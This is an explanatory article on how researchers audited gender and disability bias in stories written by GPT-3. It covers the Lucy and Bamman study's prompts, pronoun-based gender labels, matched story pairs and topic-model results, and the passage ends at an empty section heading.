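# Gender and disability bias in stories written by GPT-3

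## GPT-3 and the idea of testing a model through its stories

OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model (a program that writes text), in 2020. Researchers soon began to test how it portrayed different groups of people. They found that female characters in its stories were more associated with family and physical appearance than male characters were, and that the wording portrayed them as less powerful. They also found that when a prompt mentioned a deaf or blind person, the text that followed was more often negative.

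There is far more evidence on gender bias than on disability bias. Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, analysed stories totalling more than 161 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Al Amin and Kabir (2022), in *A Disability Lens towards Biases in GPT-3 Generated Open-Ended Languages*, used 14 sentence openings of a few words each and called their findings preliminary. They limited the generated text to 20 words, which is hardly long enough for a story. Still, both studies follow the plan of a story audit, in which researchers have a language model write many stories and measure how the stories portray groups of people.

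### The model

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI trained it on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, to estimate which token comes next in a given stretch of text. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and estimating again. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and the text the model adds is called the completion.

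In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened an API that let other companies' software send prompts to OpenAI's machines and get completions back. It did not offer the model for download, citing the cost of running it and the risk of misuse among its reasons. OpenAI also acknowledged in the announcement that the models "do exhibit biases that will be reflected in generated text". Within nine months, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day. One customer, Fable Studio, used it to write dialogue for characters in interactive stories, so bias in GPT-3's fiction could already reach an audience.

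Customers could choose among four basic versions, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Lucy and Bamman tested davinci, the largest. The research group EleutherAI compared davinci's scores on four tests with those that OpenAI's paper gives for the 175-billion-parameter model and found them within 1.4 percentage points of each other. EleutherAI called this suggestive. It doesn't prove that the two are the same model, but it is a reasonable basis for treating OpenAI's own bias tests and the later story audit as tests of much the same model.

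Davinci had not been trained to follow instructions, so it just continued the text it was given. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* shows GPT-3 responding to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests of the same kind (explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain the big bang), because a list of such requests is a plausible continuation. InstructGPT, a later set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI did train to follow instructions, began to tell the child about the moon. The best way to get a story from davinci was therefore to give it the beginning of one.

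OpenAI no longer offers any of these early models. Its *GPT-4 API general availability* set January 4, 2024 as the end date for davinci and for the InstructGPT models, including text-davinci-002. Davinci's replacement, davinci-002, is a new model despite the similar name. Outsiders could reach the original only through the API, so they can no longer repeat an early audit on the model it tested and can only reanalyse any stories the researchers kept.

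### Why one prompt yields many stories

GPT-3 does not simply write down the likeliest next token. It draws one at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, and a setting called temperature controls how much the odds favour them. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, give the formula:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}$$

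Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, $t$ is the temperature, and $p_i$ is the chance of drawing that token. The higher the temperature, the more even the chances. At a temperature of zero, the model in practice always picks the token with the highest score.

The temperature setting can change how much bias a test finds. Suppose the next word must be "he" or "she", and at a temperature of 1 the chances are 60% and 40%. At 0.9, the setting used in both GPT-3 audits, "he" comes up 61% of the time. At 0.2 it comes up 88% of the time, and at zero it always comes up. A researcher who ran the test at zero would find no women, even though "she" had a 40% chance at a temperature of 1.

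Each draw also changes what follows, since the model estimates every new token from all the text so far. Lucy and Bamman took one prompt from Mahasweta Devi's *Imaginary Maps*: "Douloti understood some and didn't understand some." In one completion, Douloti is a "he" who does not care to understand, and in another, a "she" who notices the sympathy of a Sister Nenn. The two stories differ in both main character and mood. Since a single story provides very little evidence about a model, an audit needs enough stories to show the model's tendencies.

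Extra completions of a single prompt add less variety than one might expect, though. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave Llama 2-Chat, a later model, the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures. Higher temperatures made the stories only slightly more novel, and also less coherent. The study used only one prompt and did not test GPT-3, but it is a reason for an audit to use many prompts as well as many completions.

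### Stereotype and representational harm

A stereotype is a fixed, overgeneralised belief about a group of people. Researchers who study bias in language systems usually place stereotyping within a broader classification of harms. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) used this classification to sort 146 papers on the subject. An allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. A representational harm arises when a system shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it, or fails to acknowledge that it exists. A story doesn't distribute resources or opportunities, so any direct harm it does is representational. Blodgett and colleagues argue that such harm matters in itself, whether or not it later leads to biased hiring decisions, for example.

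Researchers disagree over whether a stereotype has to be negative. Blodgett and colleagues describe stereotyping as the spread of negative generalisations. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, include positive and neutral ones too. On their account, a stereotype treats the members of a group as alike, and as different from other people, in some respect that supposedly marks a real member of the group, so praise can also be a stereotype. This broader definition suits stories better, because fiction seldom insults women outright but often describes heroines as beautiful. Under this definition, an audit that only counts negative words will miss some stereotypes.

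Gender bias in stories can affect both who appears and how the text portrays them. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists under-representation and stereotyping as separate representational harms. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives an example of under-representation, an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. Either harm can occur without the other. A model could write as many women as men but put every woman in a kitchen, or it could write few women without stereotyping them. Lucy and Bamman found GPT-3 unbalanced in both respects, with more masculine characters than feminine ones and different subject matter around each.

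### The steps of a story audit

GPT-3 is no longer in use, but researchers still follow this procedure in the same order, with different tools. A recent example is *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a multilingual dataset for analysing stories written by language models.

Researchers begin by choosing prompts. A prompt can name the group, as "A deaf person" does, or leave it open, like a sentence from a novel that contains a name but no pronoun. Naming the group is simpler, but it makes the group the topic. Brown and colleagues warned that their own prompts had primed the model to write about race, rather than testing how race comes up unprompted. The researchers then have the model complete each prompt, usually several times.

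Next, researchers identify the people in each text and the group each person belongs to. This is easy if the prompt named the group. If it did not, a program has to find the characters, match each "he" or "she" to the right name and assign a label, and its mistakes affect every later result. Lucy and Bamman call characters feminine or masculine when their pronouns, title or name mark them as female or male in the text. These labels describe how the text presents a character, since characters in generated stories can't report their own gender.

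The researchers then turn the prose into numbers. They may estimate how much of a story concerns war or family, use a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to label a passage positive or negative, or measure how close in meaning the words around a character are to a list of words for beauty or strength. These measures only approximate what a reader would notice.

The last step is to compare the groups, and the result depends on the standard used. Lucy and Bamman compared GPT-3's stories with passages from published novels to see whether the model's gender gaps differed from those in human fiction. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, used US labour statistics instead. They studied GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and collected 396,000 completions of openings such as "The woman works as a". Eight jobs made up half of the answers for women, compared with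 sixteen for men. Yet for most occupations the model's output followed the skew of the actual workforce, and where it differed, it tended to be closer to equal shares of women and men. The model therefore looks biased if the standard is equality, but roughly accurate, or even slightly less skewed than reality, if the standard is the labour market. Kirk and colleagues left open which standard a model ought to meet.

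### What single sentences had already shown

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-3 for gender bias used sentence openings rather than stories. Brown and colleagues gave the model openings of the form "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared how likely a male word, such as "man", and a female word were to come next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. Legislator, banker, professor emeritus, mason, millwright and sheriff leaned heavily male, while midwife, nurse, receptionist and housekeeper leaned female.

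They then put an adjective in front of the occupation. To summarise the gender lean, they divided the female probability by the male one, took the logarithm, and averaged the result over all occupations. Zero would mean balance, and a negative number would mean a male lean.

| Opening | Average lean |
|---|---|
| "The [occupation] was a" | −1.11 |
| "The competent [occupation] was a" | −2.14 |
| "The incompetent [occupation] was a" | −1.15 |

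If the logarithms are natural, −1.11 means that the male words were about three times as likely as the female ones for a typical occupation, and −2.14 means about eight and a half times. Adding "incompetent" made almost no difference, so the jump came from a link between competence and men rather than from adding just any adjective.

In another test, Brown and colleagues gave the model sentences with a job-holder, a second person and a pronoun, and asked whom the pronoun meant. When the right answer was the job-holder, the largest model was correct 81.7% of the time for female pronouns and 76.7% for male ones. It was the only size of GPT-3 that did better with female pronouns. So although the model leaned strongly towards men when it had no other clues, it still usually matched "she" to the job-holder when the sentence called for it.

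To study how GPT-3 described men and women, Brown and colleagues used openings such as "He was very" and "She was very", generated 800 outputs for each, and looked for adjectives and adverbs that appeared much more often with one gender. They concluded that the model more often described women with words about appearance, such as "beautiful" and "gorgeous", while the adjectives for men covered a wider range. This result depends heavily on "beautiful", which appeared 158 times, while "gorgeous" appeared 28 times. The other eight words on the female list, among them "bubbly", "petite" and "pregnant", appeared between 8 and 12 times each, below the average of 23.9 for all the words the team counted for women. Because the openings almost require an adjective, they are also a poor guide to how often the model would mention a woman's looks unprompted. The team called the analysis preliminary.

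### What a whole story adds

A story can show more about how a model portrays a character than a single sentence like "The detective was a woman." It can show whether she solves the case or waits to be rescued, whether the plot follows her work or her marriage, and whether she gives the orders. It also has main and minor characters, a subject that the model can keep up or drop, and verbs that show who acts and who is acted on. A story can even contain a mismatch that no short test would pick up, such as a female general whose chapters are mostly about her children.

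Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether models with little bias in single sentences also show little bias in stories. They ran common short-sentence tests of gender and occupation on seven later models from two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, and then had each model write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have one of 40 occupations. Picking the least biased model on the short tests was no better than chance at finding the one that wrote the least biased stories. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, for instance, the middle one was least biased on all three short-sentence measures, but on only one of the three in the bedtime stories.

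Lum and colleagues tested only seven models, and GPT-3 was not among them, but their result is a good reason to test stories directly when stories are the concern. It also limits what one can conclude from story audits, because bias in the bedtime stories did not predict bias in the other writing tasks they tried, which were user profiles and language-learning exercises. Their measure was also narrow, because they classed each story as male or female by whichever pronouns were in the majority. This records who appears but not how the text portrays them. A story about a girl who becomes an engineer by building a bridge would count the same as one about a girl who becomes an engineer because her father arranges it.

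## How the gender study built comparable stories

To compare GPT-3's heroines with its heroes, Lucy and Bamman needed stories that differed only in the main character's gender. They took their prompts from published novels so they could compare each generated story with the novelist's own continuation. They also looked for prompts that GPT-3 had continued once with a "he" and once with a "she".

### Sentences from 402 novels

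The prompts came from 402 works of contemporary fiction in English. The books were bestsellers, Pulitzer Prize winners, novels by Black authors from the Black Book Interactive Project, or "global Anglophone" fiction, meaning books from outside the United States and Britain.

BookNLP, a program for analysing novels, picked out the main characters, who had to be among the 2% mentioned most often in their book and have at least 50 mentions. This produced 2,154 characters, between five and six per novel. For each one, Lucy and Bamman randomly drew ten sentences that were longer than three tokens, came from narration rather than dialogue, contained just one character's name (a single word), and had no masculine or feminine pronouns.

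The ban on pronouns was meant to leave the character's gender open, but it did not always succeed, because a name like "Mary" strongly suggests a gender and the rule still allowed words like "wife". Since only one name was allowed, the model had to invent most of the supporting characters.

Davinci completed each prompt five times, at a temperature of 0.9 and with a limit of 1,800 tokens. There were ten prompts for each of 2,154 characters, which gave 21,540 prompts and 107,700 stories. The corpus has 161 million tokens, an average of about 1,500 tokens per story, or somewhat more than a thousand words.

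The 107,700 stories are not independent of one another, because five share each prompt, fifty share each main character, and an average of about 270 share each source novel. A statistical test that treats them as independent will tend to make the results look more certain than they are.

### The novelist's version as a control

For every prompt, Lucy and Bamman also took an excerpt from the original novel that began with the same sentence. They cut it to the average length of GPT-3's stories from that prompt. The sentence about Douloti has six continuations, five by GPT-3 and one from Devi's book.

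| | GPT-3 stories | Book excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts per prompt | 5 | 1 |
| Texts in all | 107,700 | 21,540 |
| Total tokens | over 161 million | over 32 million |
| Tokens per text | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |

If GPT-3 writes more about family when the main character is a woman, the reason may be that the novelist had already put her in a domestic scene in the prompt. The excerpts help to check this because they show what human writers wrote from the same starting points. They are not a neutral standard, though, since novels also contain plenty of stereotypes.

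The control would also fail if GPT-3 had memorised the novels and was reciting them, because the researchers would then be comparing the books with themselves. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) tested two later OpenAI models for this kind of memory by hiding the one name in a short passage from a novel and asking the model to supply it, which is almost impossible without knowing the book. GPT-4 succeeded 24% of the time with novels published before 1923, but only 2% to 3% of the time with bestsellers, Pulitzer nominees, global Anglophone fiction and novels by Black authors, the kinds of books that Lucy and Bamman used. Always guessing "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time. Some novels were exceptions, such as the first Harry Potter at 76%, and the study did not cover davinci. Still, these results make large-scale recitation an unlikely explanation for any likeness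 between the stories and the books.

### How the characters got their gender labels

Lucy and Bamman then had to decide which characters were feminine and which were masculine. They tried three kinds of evidence in order.

1. **Pronouns.** A program linked each pronoun to a named character. If at least 75% of a character's pronouns were "she" or "her", the character counted as feminine, and if at least 75% were "he" or "his", as masculine.
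2. **Titles.** If a character had no pronouns, the researchers looked for a gendered title, such as "Mr" or "Miss".
3. **Names.** If there was no title either, they looked the name up in US birth records for 1990 to 2019 and assigned a gender if at least 90% of the babies with that name had it.

A character with eight "she"s and two "he"s would count as feminine, while one with seven "she"s and three "he"s would count as neither feminine nor masculine. For the books, the researchers pooled a character's pronouns across all the excerpts. They labelled characters separately in each GPT-3 story because the model could make the same character a man in one story and a woman in the next.

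The 75% rule allows for the many mistakes in linking pronouns to names. Lucy and Bamman used a linking model that Bamman, Lewke and Mansoor (2019), in *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature*, had trained on passages from 100 works of fiction published between 1719 and 1922. The 2019 paper scored the model from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines the share of its links that were right with the share of the right links it found. The model scored 79.3 when human annotators had already marked every mention of a person, place or thing, and 68.1 when software had to find the mentions too. Pronouns are probably easier to link than these averages suggest, because 95% of those in the annotated passages had an earlier mention of the same person or thing within the previous nine mentions. But the model was trained on older fiction, so it may well have made new kinds of mistakes on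 GPT-3's stories.

Consistent bias in linking pronouns to characters would be worse than random mistakes. Lucy and Bamman acknowledge that such programs can learn gender stereotypes. If the program more readily links an ambiguous "he" to a general than to a nurse, it will label more characters in war stories as masculine. The audit would then find a link between men and war that came partly from its own software.

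In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, an audit of later models, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked each model to give the main character a full name, then labelled gender from the name rather than from pronouns. They argued that in a story with several people it is hard to tell whether "he" is the protagonist, and that a first-person story may contain no "he" or "she" for the protagonist. When they checked 3,000 stories by hand, the labels were right 98.8% of the time. Lucy and Bamman report no such check. Labelling by name would not have worked for their matched stories, though, because the name stays the same and only the gender changes.

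### Whom the labels miss

Pronouns showed the gender of most main characters, but 48.3% of the 734,560 characters in the data had no pronouns. Those characters, most of them presumably minor, were labelled by title or name, or not at all.

Names predict gender much more accurately for some people than for others. In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) surveyed 19,924 social science authors and compared their reported gender with the predictions of genderize.io, a popular tool. The tool was wrong for only 4.6% of people overall, but for 43% of Chinese women and every nonbinary person, since it had no nonbinary label. Lockhart and colleagues also note that "Andrea" is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's in Italy. Lucy and Bamman applied US name records to fiction from many countries, so they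 had the same problem.

Their 90% threshold reduces wrong labels but leaves more characters unlabeled. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, measured this trade-off on the names of 11,999 marathon runners. When they kept only the most accurate tool's guesses with at least 90% confidence, the share of wrong labels fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about a fifth of the runners had no label. Without the threshold, the tool was wrong for 13% of runners from Asia and 0.4% of those from Europe.

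US birth records have no category for nonbinary people, and programs that link pronouns to characters handle pronouns other than "he" and "she" poorly. A character referred to as both "he" and "she" may be gender-fluid, or the program may have merged two characters by mistake, and Lucy and Bamman did not try to tell these cases apart. The audit therefore can't show how GPT-3 portrays nonbinary people. It also reveals little about first-person narrators, because the pronoun "I" doesn't indicate gender, as Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018) note in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*.

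### Matched stories

Even with good labels, comparing all the feminine stories with all the masculine ones would mix the effect of the character's gender with the effect of the prompt. A heroine's prompt might come from a kitchen scene and a hero's from a battlefield, and GPT-3 might simply have continued the scene. To remove this difference, Lucy and Bamman looked for prompts that had produced both a feminine and a masculine main character, and paired the resulting stories at random. They left out stories in which they had labelled the main character's gender by name, so the remaining labels were based on pronouns.

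For example, the two Douloti stories, one about a "he" and one about a "she", used the same prompt, name and model settings, so any difference between them must have arisen after the prompt ended.

Lucy and Bamman found 7,334 such stories, about 7% of the corpus, and repeated their analyses on them. The gaps in topics and in the words for appearance and power mostly remained, so the prompts alone can't have caused them.

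The price of matching is that it favours names whose gender GPT-3 finds ambiguous. If $p$ is the chance that the model makes a character male, and it otherwise makes the character female, the chance that five completions include at least one of each is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

A name that the model treats as male half the time has a 94% chance of appearing in the matched set. The chance falls to 41% for a name treated as male 90% of the time, and to 5% at 99%. Characters called Mary or John will therefore hardly ever appear in the set, while unisex names and names unfamiliar to the model will be common. GPT-3 might stereotype a Mary more or less strongly than a Douloti, but the matched stories can't show which.

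Labelling mistakes also matter more here. GPT-3 seldom writes a character named Mary as a man, so when the data label a Mary as masculine, there is a fair chance that the program has matched her with another character's pronouns. Random mistakes would blur the differences between the two groups and make the model look less biased than it is, while mistakes that follow stereotypes would exaggerate those differences and make it look more biased.

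### Did the pronoun shape the plot, or the plot the pronoun?

Matching has a deeper limitation because GPT-3 chose the pronoun itself while writing the story. In an ordinary experiment, the researcher sets the cause and then observes the effect. Here, writing "he" may make a war more likely, but "he" may also be more likely if the story has already turned towards war.

The second route can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose half of a prompt's completions turn to war before any pronoun appears. The model then makes the main character male in 80% of the war stories and 40% of the others, and the pronoun has no effect on the rest of the plot. Of the stories with a male lead, 67% will be about war, compared with 25% of those with a female lead. A matched comparison would find this gap of 42 percentage points even though changing the pronoun would not have changed the plot.

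Whether the pronoun influences the plot or the plot influences the pronoun, the model has linked men with war, so the finding of a stereotype stands. Both explanations fit Lucy and Bamman's conclusion that GPT-3 has "internally linked stereotypical contexts to gender". The difference matters more to someone who wants to use the model. A writer who asks for a heroine will tend to get a stereotyped story if the pronoun influences the plot, but may still get a war story with a woman in it if the plot influences the pronoun.

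In the Douloti pair, the pronoun is the second word of one story and the third of the other, so there was hardly any plot before it to influence it. If the pronoun were always the first word to differ, the pairs would be close to a randomised experiment, with identical text up to a random draw and different text after it. Lucy and Bamman do not report how early the pronouns usually came. Anyone with the stories could check this and repeat the analysis on the pairs in which the pronoun was the first word to differ.

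They did call for future studies to use causal inference and more carefully designed prompts. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, developed one such causal method. They treat each random draw as a contest in which the model writes the token with the highest total:

$$t_i = \arg\max_t \,(\log d_{i,t} + u_{i,t})$$

Here $d_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ at step $i$, and $u_{i,t}$ is a random number. By saving the random numbers, the researchers can change one word of a finished text and have the model rewrite the rest using the same numbers. In their example, Captain Lyra sails to the Golden Isle and loses her crew and family for the sake of treasure. When they changed her name to Maeve and reran the story, it began the same way but ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. Both captains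 are women, so even a change unrelated to gender can alter a plot, which is another reason to compare many pairs.

Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias. They had Llama 3, a later model, invent census records for 114 people, then switched each person's sex and had the model regenerate the text that followed. After the switch, incomes stayed the same or fell for most of the people who were originally male, and stayed the same or rose for most who were originally female. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have missed the effect. The method requires control of the model's random draws, so nobody can apply it to davinci now that OpenAI has withdrawn that model.

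A simpler remedy is to put the gender in the prompt, where the plot can't affect it. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories, using requests that were identical except for the word "daughter" or "son". They analysed 62,873 stories. Any consistent difference between the two groups must come from that word, though it describes the child listening rather than the character. With davinci, adding "He" or "She" to the end of each prompt would have fixed the character's gender.

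### More men than women

Lucy and Bamman's first result is a count, so it doesn't depend on this causal reasoning. Masculine characters outnumbered feminine ones both in GPT-3's stories and in the book excerpts. The gap was slightly smaller, but still present, when the main character was a woman. If the count includes her, the other characters must have been men even more often than the totals suggest.

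Labelling errors could account for a little of the surplus of men. Underwood and colleagues report that 94.7% of the characters BookNLP labelled as women in novels were women, and that it found 83.1% of all the women. For men, the figures were 91.3% and 85.7%. At those rates, a cast with equal numbers of men and women would be labelled as having about 93 women for every 100 men. The GPT-3 study used a somewhat different labelling procedure, so this is only a rough guide. Labels based on names are the least reliable part of that procedure, but the surplus remained when Lucy and Bamman counted only characters with pronouns, who probably also play larger roles.

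Fiction has long had this imbalance. According to McGill Reporter's *Creative writing not so creative when it comes to women*, Eve Kraicer and Andrew Piper counted 26,400 characters in 1,330 novels from 2001 to 2015 and found nearly two men for every woman, although the protagonists were almost evenly divided. The author's gender made little difference. Underwood and colleagues found that the author's gender made a large difference when they measured how many words describe each gender instead of counting characters. Women received only a quarter to a third of the description in books by men, and a share much closer to equal in books by women. Stuhler (2024) likewise attributes part of the surplus of male characters to the surplus of male authors.

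GPT-3's surplus of male characters was thus what one would expect from a model that imitates published fiction. However, Chen and colleagues found that later language models write more female characters than male ones.

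## Family, appearance, politics and war: which topics follow which characters

GPT-3 wrote more male characters than female ones, and the topics of its stories also differed by the main character's gender. Stories with a female main character contained more about family and looks, while those with a male main character contained more about politics, war and machines. Lucy and Bamman measured this with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. The differences are modest, and some of them partly reflect how the method builds its topics.

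### How a topic model sorts words

They used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, calls the simplest topic model. In LDA, a topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. In a topic about war, "soldier" has a high probability and "pudding" a very low one. All the texts share the same topics but contain them in different proportions.

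LDA assumes that a writer first picks the proportions of topics in a text, say 60% war, 30% family and 10% machines. For each word, the writer then draws a topic at random in those proportions, and a word at random from that topic. Nobody writes like this, and the assumption ignores word order, but it lets a program work backwards from real texts to the topics and proportions that could plausibly have produced them. The program assigns every word to a topic and then repeatedly revises the assignments, favouring topics that are already common in the same text and already contain the same word. "Soldier", "camp" and "enemy" end up in the same topic because they often appear in the same stories.

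Lucy and Bamman ran a topic model on all the GPT-3 stories and book excerpts, using single words and two-word phrases such as "united states". The model produced 50 topics and gave each text a share of every topic, with the shares adding up to 1. Because one model covered both kinds of text, the family topic is the same list of words for GPT-3 as for the novelists, so the two can be compared. The texts were also a suitable length. Jockers and Mimno (2012), in *Significant Themes in 19th-Century Literature*, found that whole novels gave vague topics, so they cut theirs into segments of about 1,000 words, not much shorter than a GPT-3 story.

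The user decides how many topics the program looks for. The best number depends on what they are looking for, according to *Topic Modeling*, the guide to Mallet, the software that Lucy and Bamman used. The default of 10 gives a broad overview, and 200 to 400 give fine detail. Lucy and Bamman chose 50 without explaining why. A person can read through all 50, but they are coarser than the 500 topics that Jockers and Mimno used.

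Lucy and Bamman removed the characters' names before training the topic model. Thompson and Mimno (2018) explain in *Authorless Topic Models* that an algorithm would group "Harry", "Ron" and "Hermione" into a topic because the names constantly occur together and hardly anywhere else. Using more topics doesn't help. In models of 1,206 science fiction novels with 125 to 1,000 topics, more than half the topics were specific to particular authors. In a gender audit, a topic made up of Marys and Annes would also show a large gender gap without revealing anything about the plots.

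The algorithm receives no information about subjects, as Blei stresses. It produces lists of words, which people then label. Lucy and Bamman, for example, chose the label "family" for a list that includes "baby", "sister" and "child". Khandelwal (2025), in *Using LLM-Based Approaches to Enhance and Automate Topic Labeling*, had a language model write such labels, but those are interpretations too.

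### How large the gaps are

For each topic $t$, Lucy and Bamman took its average share in stories with a feminine main character and subtracted its average share in stories with a masculine one:

$$\Delta T(t) = P(t \mid F) - P(t \mid M)$$

Suppose that family takes up 6% of one heroine's story and 2% of another's, and 3% and 1% of two heroes' stories. The averages are 4% and 2%, so $\Delta T$ is 0.02. A positive number means that the topic leans feminine, and a negative one that it leans masculine. These are the topics with the largest gaps:

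| Topic | Some of its likeliest words | All stories | Matched stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | really, want, going, feel, things | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Family | baby, sister, child, girl, mom | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Appearance | woman, girl, hair, face, eyes | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Politics | people, country, government, president | −0.008 | −0.003 |
| War | men, soldiers, enemy, camp, battle | −0.008 | −0.006 |
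| Machines | plane, ship, pilot, computer, screen | −0.008 | −0.004 |

The family gap of 0.014 amounts to 14 extra words in every thousand that the model counts, so stories about heroines and heroes draw on the same topics with a somewhat different emphasis.

A small gap between heroines and heroes can still be large relative to the topic's average share. With 50 topics, the average share is 0.02. If family were an average topic, a gap of 0.014 could mean 0.027 for heroines and 0.013 for heroes, about twice as much. If family took up a tenth of all the text, the same gap would mean 0.107 against 0.093, only 15% more. Lucy and Bamman do not report the topics' average shares, so the ratios are unknown. Jockers and Mimno found a tiny gap with a large ratio in their collection of 19th-century novels, where women's fashion made up only about a quarter of one percent of the text but female authors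 wrote about it more than twice as much as male authors did.

The three feminine topics in the table also have larger gaps, which add up to 0.039, compared with −0.024 for the three masculine ones. Since the topic shares in every text add up to 1, the gaps for all 50 topics must cancel out, so the other 44 together lean masculine by 0.015. The extra material in stories about masculine characters is therefore spread more thinly across subjects, including sports and crime.

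An average can't show whether a topic appears a little in many stories or takes up much of a few, though readers of GPT-3's fiction would find these quite different. If one in every 50 stories about men were 40% war, and nothing else differed, that would produce the gap of 0.008. Jockers and Mimno found a similar pattern in novels, in a topic they called "Enemies". Almost every novel by a woman contained the same very small amount of it, while the amount in men's novels varied widely. The 20 novels with the most, all by men, averaged nearly 12%.

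All six gaps were statistically significant after Lucy and Bamman corrected for multiple comparisons. But their test treated stories as independent, although many share a prompt or a source novel. Jockers and Mimno shuffled gender labels many times to see how often chance produced an equally large gap. This method would suit the matched stories, where the same prompt produced a heroine in one story and a hero in the other, if the labels were swapped at random within each pair.

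### What the topics contain

Some of the lean towards female characters comes from the topics' vocabulary. The ten most likely words in the family topic include "sister", "girl", "mom" and "mama", but only one male word, "father". The top ten for appearance include "woman", "girl" and "women". A story about a heroine will use such words more often even if its plot has nothing to do with family or appearance, and the topic model will tend to assign them to those topics. The war topic has a milder version of the problem, because its most likely word is "men".

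The lists for politics and machines contain no gendered words, so those two results are the clearest evidence of a difference in subject matter. Their gaps are also the two smallest in the matched stories, at −0.003 and −0.004. Retraining the model without gendered nouns would show how much of the family and appearance gaps remains.

The largest gap, for the topic "life", is the hardest to interpret. Its top words include "really", "time", "sure", "lot" and "things", which suggest a chatty or reflective style at least as much as a subject. Jockers and Mimno kept only nouns in their model because they wanted themes, a filter that would have removed much of this list. GPT-3 may write about women in a more conversational style, which isn't obviously a stereotype about women's lives.

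Ten words are also weak evidence for a topic's label. *Words Alone*, an article on topic models in the humanities, shows this with ships' logs, treating each voyage as a text and each position at sea as a word. In a model with nine topics, seven of the ten most common places in one topic suggested transatlantic shipping. A map of the whole topic showed that it also included whaling grounds in the Pacific, none of which were in the top ten. A model with 25 topics produced several distinct whaling topics. Mixed topics are much harder to spot in a list of words than on a map.

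Topics can also hide gender differences. In a topic they had labelled "Convents and Abbeys", Jockers and Mimno found that female authors favoured words such as "abbess" and "nuns", while male authors favoured "monks" and "brotherhood". Similarly, GPT-3's family topic might consist of babies and mothers in one group of stories and fathers and inheritance in the other. $\Delta T$ would not show this difference if the topic's totals were equal in both groups.

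### Whether another run would give the same topics

The ranking in the table partly depends on the choice of 50 topics. Politics and war overlap, since "war" is among the top ten words of both. If a model with fewer topics merged them and nothing else changed, the combined topic would have a gap of −0.016, almost as large as the one for "life". A model with more topics might split family into several topics with smaller gaps.

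The topics also depend on chance, because the program starts from random assignments. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of discussions on Reddit, reran its LDA model with five other random starting points. The overlap between corresponding topics averaged about 0.34, roughly the score for two lists of ten words sharing five words. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) concludes more generally that one reported run can't show whether its topics are typical. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) tried nine different numbers of topics and found that the starting point mattered most with 5 topics and least with 200.

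Lucy and Bamman report only one topic model, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The overall pattern is more reliable because the program never received the characters' gender labels, so an unlucky run would be more likely to blur the differences than to invent a consistent split between family and war. LDA was also a reasonable choice. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) used it to represent traditional topic models, citing earlier research that had found it the most stable.

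### Matched stories and novels

Lucy and Bamman checked whether the pattern also held in the matched stories by correlating the 50 values of $\Delta T$ for all the stories with the 50 values for the matched stories. A correlation of 1 would mean the pairs of values fit a straight line perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.91, so topics that lean feminine in the full set generally do so in the matched set as well.

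A correlation doesn't measure the overall size of the gaps, though. If every gap had shrunk by half, the correlation would still be 1. In the matched stories, the family gap halved, the politics gap fell by more than half, and the appearance gap hardly changed. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the decrease. Matching also favours ambiguous names, which may have reduced the gaps too if GPT-3 attaches weaker stereotypes to them.

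The correlation between the gaps in GPT-3's stories and those in the book excerpts was 0.84, which is good evidence that the model's stereotypes resemble those of published fiction. It does not show that GPT-3 amplifies them, because doubling or halving all the model's gaps would not change the correlation. Testing for amplification would require comparing the sizes of the gaps topic by topic. Some of the similarity also comes from the shared opening sentences. A correlation between the books and the matched stories would be more informative, because the openings could no longer favour one gender.

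A similar split in topics has long existed in fiction. Jockers and Mimno found that in 19th-century novels, women wrote more about fashion, children, sorrow and facial features, while men wrote more about guns, soldiers and battle. Topics alone identified an author's gender correctly about 81% of the time. These findings concern authors rather than characters, but they show that a model trained on books could learn from a lot of material of this kind.

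In their study of bedtime stories by newer models, Muthukumarana and colleagues start from the principle that changing a child's gender shouldn't systematically restrict the activities and roles in the stories unless the request gives a reason. By that standard, a stereotype is a fault even if the model copied it faithfully from fiction.

### How long a topic lasts

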